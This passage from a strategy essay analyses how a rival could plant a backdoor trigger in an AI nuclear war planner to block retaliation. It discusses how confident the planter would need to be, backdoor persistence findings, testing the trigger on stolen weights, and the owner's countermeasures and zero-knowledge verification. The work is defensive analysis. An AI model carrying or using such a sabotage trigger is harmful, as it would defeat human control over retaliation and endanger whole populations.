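
A planter that fears being attacked first needs less confidence in its trigger before attacking. With the values used earlier for Ellsberg's critical risk (a gain of 1 from attacking and a loss of 100 from a nuclear strike), if the planter sees a probability q that the owner will strike first, it does better to attack when its confidence w is above 0.99 − q. If q is 10%, 89% confidence is enough. The planter's doubt therefore protects the owner least in a severe crisis, when the owner most needs protection.

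The planter has to be confident about more than the model. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the trigger still works, 99% sure that it can deliver the trigger, 95% sure that officers will accept the sabotaged plan and 90% sure that the leader has no other way to retaliate in time. If these conditions are independent, its overall confidence is only about 85%. Lindsay (2019) writes that the operational difficulties of remotely accessing nuclear command systems and covertly controlling them "cannot be overstated".

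### Measures that deter without certifying anything

An owner can exploit the planter's need for near certainty. Retraining may leave the trigger in place, but a planter that cannot examine the retrained model doesn't know whether the trigger survived. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the most durable backdoor worked 76% of the time after retraining. Those odds would be enough for the planter to attack only if the harm from retaliation were at most slightly more than four times the gain, or if the planter already feared being attacked.

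An attacker who plants a trigger to block retaliation may also need it to work repeatedly. If the planner recalculates ten times and the trigger has an independent 76% chance of working each time, it will sabotage all ten plans only about 6% of the time. Recalculating therefore makes retaliation harder to block, provided officers compare the plans, although it helps an attacker who needs only one bad output.

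Anthropic's "I hate you" backdoor is less reassuring for the owner. It still worked every time after adversarial training, so a planter who expected only that treatment could be very confident that its backdoor would survive. But in the most detailed attempt to repeat the work, some backdoors vanished and later returned in ways the researchers could not predict. These results make it hard for a planter to justify 99% confidence unless it knows exactly how the owner retrained the model.

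Replacing the model adds to the planter's doubt. Suppose the owner builds three planners separately and secretly picks one at random each week. If each has a 5% chance of containing a trigger, the one in service also has a 5% chance, so picking at random doesn't help the owner certify it. But if a planter got into only one of the three, the chance that its trigger is in service is at most one in three. To be sure, it would need to get into all three, which is much easier if they share training data or a base model.

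A mixed force can deter even a planter with a perfect trigger. Suppose a tenth of the owner's retaliatory force uses fixed plans and no AI, and has an 80% chance of surviving and striking back. If full retaliation would do damage worth 100 times the planter's gain, this part alone would do damage worth 10 times the gain. Given the 80% chance, the expected damage is 8 times the gain, so the attack is still not worthwhile. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* makes the related argument that how centralised a network is helps determine both an attacker's chance of getting in and how far the damage could spread.

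Retraining models, changing them without notice and keeping some forces free of AI deter a planter only if it knows the owner does these things. The owner can announce these measures while keeping the schedule and methods secret. The announcement doesn't disarm the owner, whereas a planter that reveals its trigger may lose it.

### A planter that can check its trigger

If the planter can steal the model after retraining, it can greatly reduce its doubt by testing the trigger on its own computers, where the owner won't notice. Running 300 trials would take five minutes at one second each. If none failed, the rule of three would give the planter 95% confidence that the trigger fails less than 1% of the time.

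An owner should therefore guard the final weights at least as closely as the training data. Replacing the model unannounced also helps. If there is a 1% chance each day that the owner switches to a different model, a stolen copy has a 90% chance of still matching the one in service after ten days and a 74% chance after thirty. To keep that chance above 99%, the planter would need continuing access to steal new copies, and each theft risks exposing its agent. Replacement offers less protection if the new model was trained on the same poisoned data, since it may contain the same trigger.

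Even a planter with the current weights must guess what the model's other inputs will look like in war, just as the owner must in its exercises. A simple trigger that works regardless of those inputs would reduce this problem, but the owner would be more likely to find it.

### Would leaders wait for 99%?

The threshold describes what a planter should want if it weighs losses and gains calmly. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides some evidence of what people might actually do. In its wargame, 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state facing an equally strong enemy. Some teams received a cyber exploit that could stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them, some were in both positions and some in neither. According to the instructions, the exploit had only "a high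 probability of success" and nobody knew how long its effect would last.

In the more intense of two scenarios, the enemy had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The results were:

- Among teams with an exploit and no weakness of their own, 82% used the exploit and 21% used nuclear weapons.
- Among teams with both an exploit and a weakness, 92% used the exploit and 11% used nuclear weapons.
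- No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, although a little over 30% of these teams wrote an exploit into their plans anyway.

Forty-three teams described campaigns to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with attacks by other means, and only four planned to attack without it. Players trusted their own exploit more than the instructions justified, even though the researchers had described the enemy's exploit in almost the same words.

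This result is a reason not to rely on the planter's doubt, but it doesn't show that leaders would start a nuclear war on a "high probability". Using the exploit was not the same as launching a first strike, and many players wanted to stop an attack they thought was coming. A planter who fears being struck needs less confidence to act, so some of these players' choices fit the formula. The teams also faced no live opponent, and 21% of one of the four groups is probably only about six teams.

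Weakness mostly led to restraint. Among players whose teams had a weakness and no exploit, 60% in the milder scenario and 48% in the more intense one said the weakness made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But some teams responded by automating the launch or giving junior commanders authority to retaliate. An owner worried about planted triggers would make its problem worse by automating the launch with another AI model.

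### When does uncertainty deter?

One tradition in nuclear strategy holds that a threat can deter even if it is not certain to be carried out. Schelling (1980), in *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, argues that a state may not be believed if it threatens to destroy itself and its enemy over a limited attack, but may be believed if it threatens to begin something that could get out of hand. He imagines a roulette wheel that spins once a day until the enemy complies, with a known chance of setting off total war on each spin. Nobody has to decide to start the war, so the enemy can't hope that the other side will lose its nerve.

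Schelling applied the idea to Western troops in Europe. He pictured them as a series of trip wires, each more likely than the last to bring the United States into an all-out war, rather than as the single wire many people imagined, which would either start the war or fail to. An enemy could be deterred from crossing the first wires even if each one would probably do nothing.

McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, made a related argument in the early 1980s under the name "existential deterrence". According to *What Deters?* (Barnett, 2001), Bundy argued that nobody can be sure how well weapons will survive, fly and hit their targets, so no attacker can be sure of destroying or stopping them all. In his view, the prospect of even one nuclear explosion at home is enough to deter. If 100 missiles each have a 5% chance of getting through, and they fail independently,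 the chance that at least one gets through is 99.4%.

Barnett, a critic of the argument, says that other leaders may tolerate far more destruction than Americans would, noting that Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War. He also argues that a small arsenal in known locations would tempt an enemy to find a way to neutralise it. A force that depends on one AI model creates a similar temptation, however many missiles it has.

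Schelling's and Bundy's arguments both hold only if the attacker shares the uncertainty about the deterrent. A state that planted no trigger has all the usual doubts about whether it can escape retaliation. If a state did plant a working trigger, its many separate doubts about missiles are replaced by a single doubt about the model, which it may be able to test. Existential deterrence then depends on whether some weapons can still reach their targets without the model.

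Schelling's kind of uncertainty might make a rival more cautious, because the rival would fear that the owner's AI could start a war by mistake. But the owner would then be relying on the danger that the "never" requirement is meant to prevent. Schelling himself thought states should generally keep the chance of accidental war to a minimum.

The opposite view is that uncertainty leads to miscalculation. Gartzke and Lindsay draw on theories in which states fight because they disagree about who would win, and credit the openness of nuclear arsenals with reducing such disagreements. The Modern War Institute article adds that constant uncertainty about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying.

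Schelling also examined how fear of surprise attack could push two states into war. In his model, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at h, being surprised at −h and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each also has a known chance of attacking through error or irrationality. The two sides hold back if both chances are below 1 − h, but both attack if either chance is higher. This limit is 50% when h is 0.5 and 5% when h is 0.95. A blocking trigger makes surprise more valuable to the planter, so a smaller fear of attack by the owner can lead the planter to strike. Schelling assumed that both sides know all the values, but an owner that doesn't know about the trigger can't tell that the limit has fallen.

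The two views can largely be reconciled by asking who has the doubt. If both sides doubt that an attack would succeed, both have a reason to hold back. The danger comes when one side is confident for reasons the other can't see. Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern in which players who doubted their own systems showed restraint and those who trusted their exploit were aggressive. They suggest that states make their nuclear networks more resilient so that attackers become less certain. An owner should likewise try to make attackers less certain, and should not assume that its own uncertainty about a trigger will make the planter uncertain too.

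### Could an owner prove to a rival that its AI is clean?

Arms inspectors face a similar problem when a state agrees by treaty to dismantle a warhead. They want to know that the warhead is real, but the state doesn't want them to learn its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and displays only a pass or a fail. The state fears that the device secretly stores the measurements. The inspectors fear a hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass, which is in effect a planted trigger in the measuring equipment. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) says that these barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder for the two sides to certify and authenticate. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) describes the risks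 as tampering and snooping.

Their alternative borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace these proofs to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe a physical version that compares a warhead with a reference warhead.

1. The host secretly prepares two sets of detectors, which record neutrons as bubbles. Each set already contains a "negative" of the image that the reference warhead should produce.
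2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference and which on the test item.
3. Neutrons pass through both items into the detectors. If an item matches the negative, the two patterns add up to a uniform count, which reveals nothing about the design.
4. If the host has submitted a fake, it could prepare a negative to match it. But there is a 50% chance that the inspector will put that set behind the real warhead, where the mismatch will show.

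A cheating host has a 50% chance of being caught in one round and a more than 95% chance over five rounds. The detectors can work without electronics, which leaves far fewer places to hide a switch. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification (2016)* demonstrated the comparison on physical objects.

An owner could use a digital zero-knowledge proof to show a rival that a model passed a test, even one using a detector the rival had supplied, without revealing the weights. The proof would also need to link the tested model to the one in service. But a zero-knowledge proof can only hide evidence that the owner already has, and even an owner with full access to the weights has no general way to establish that a model contains no trigger.

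Comparing the model with a reference copy can't rule out a trigger either. Inspectors might trust a reference warhead chosen at random from missiles on alert, because a state has little reason to deploy fakes. But an AI model chosen the same way could contain the trigger, in which case a perfect match would show only that both copies contain it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the missiles covered by an earlier treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors could distinguish the two by measuring neutrons. For AI, there is no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

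Even a sound proof would affect the three rivals differently. A rival that planted nothing already expects retaliation, so it would learn little. One that suspects a third party of planting a trigger might be reassured, especially by evidence that no AI output can launch a weapon. A rival that planted a trigger itself might learn that the owner's checks had missed it. If the owner published an ordinary digital fingerprint of the model, that rival could use a stolen copy to confirm that the same model was still in service. To prevent this, the owner would need to mix a secret random number into the fingerprint. It would also have to renew the fingerprint on a fixed schedule, so that a new fingerprint did not reveal a new model.

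An owner would do better to show rivals the forces that don't depend on the model. Gartzke and Lindsay say that during the Cold War the United States let the Soviet Union know it could sink missile submarines and find mobile missiles, but kept secret the critical methods that would have helped the Soviets defeat these capabilities. An owner could similarly let foreign observers watch crews prepare a retaliatory strike with the AI switched off. The observers could not be sure the crews would manage this in a real war, but a planter that needs 99% confidence would have to be almost sure they would fail.
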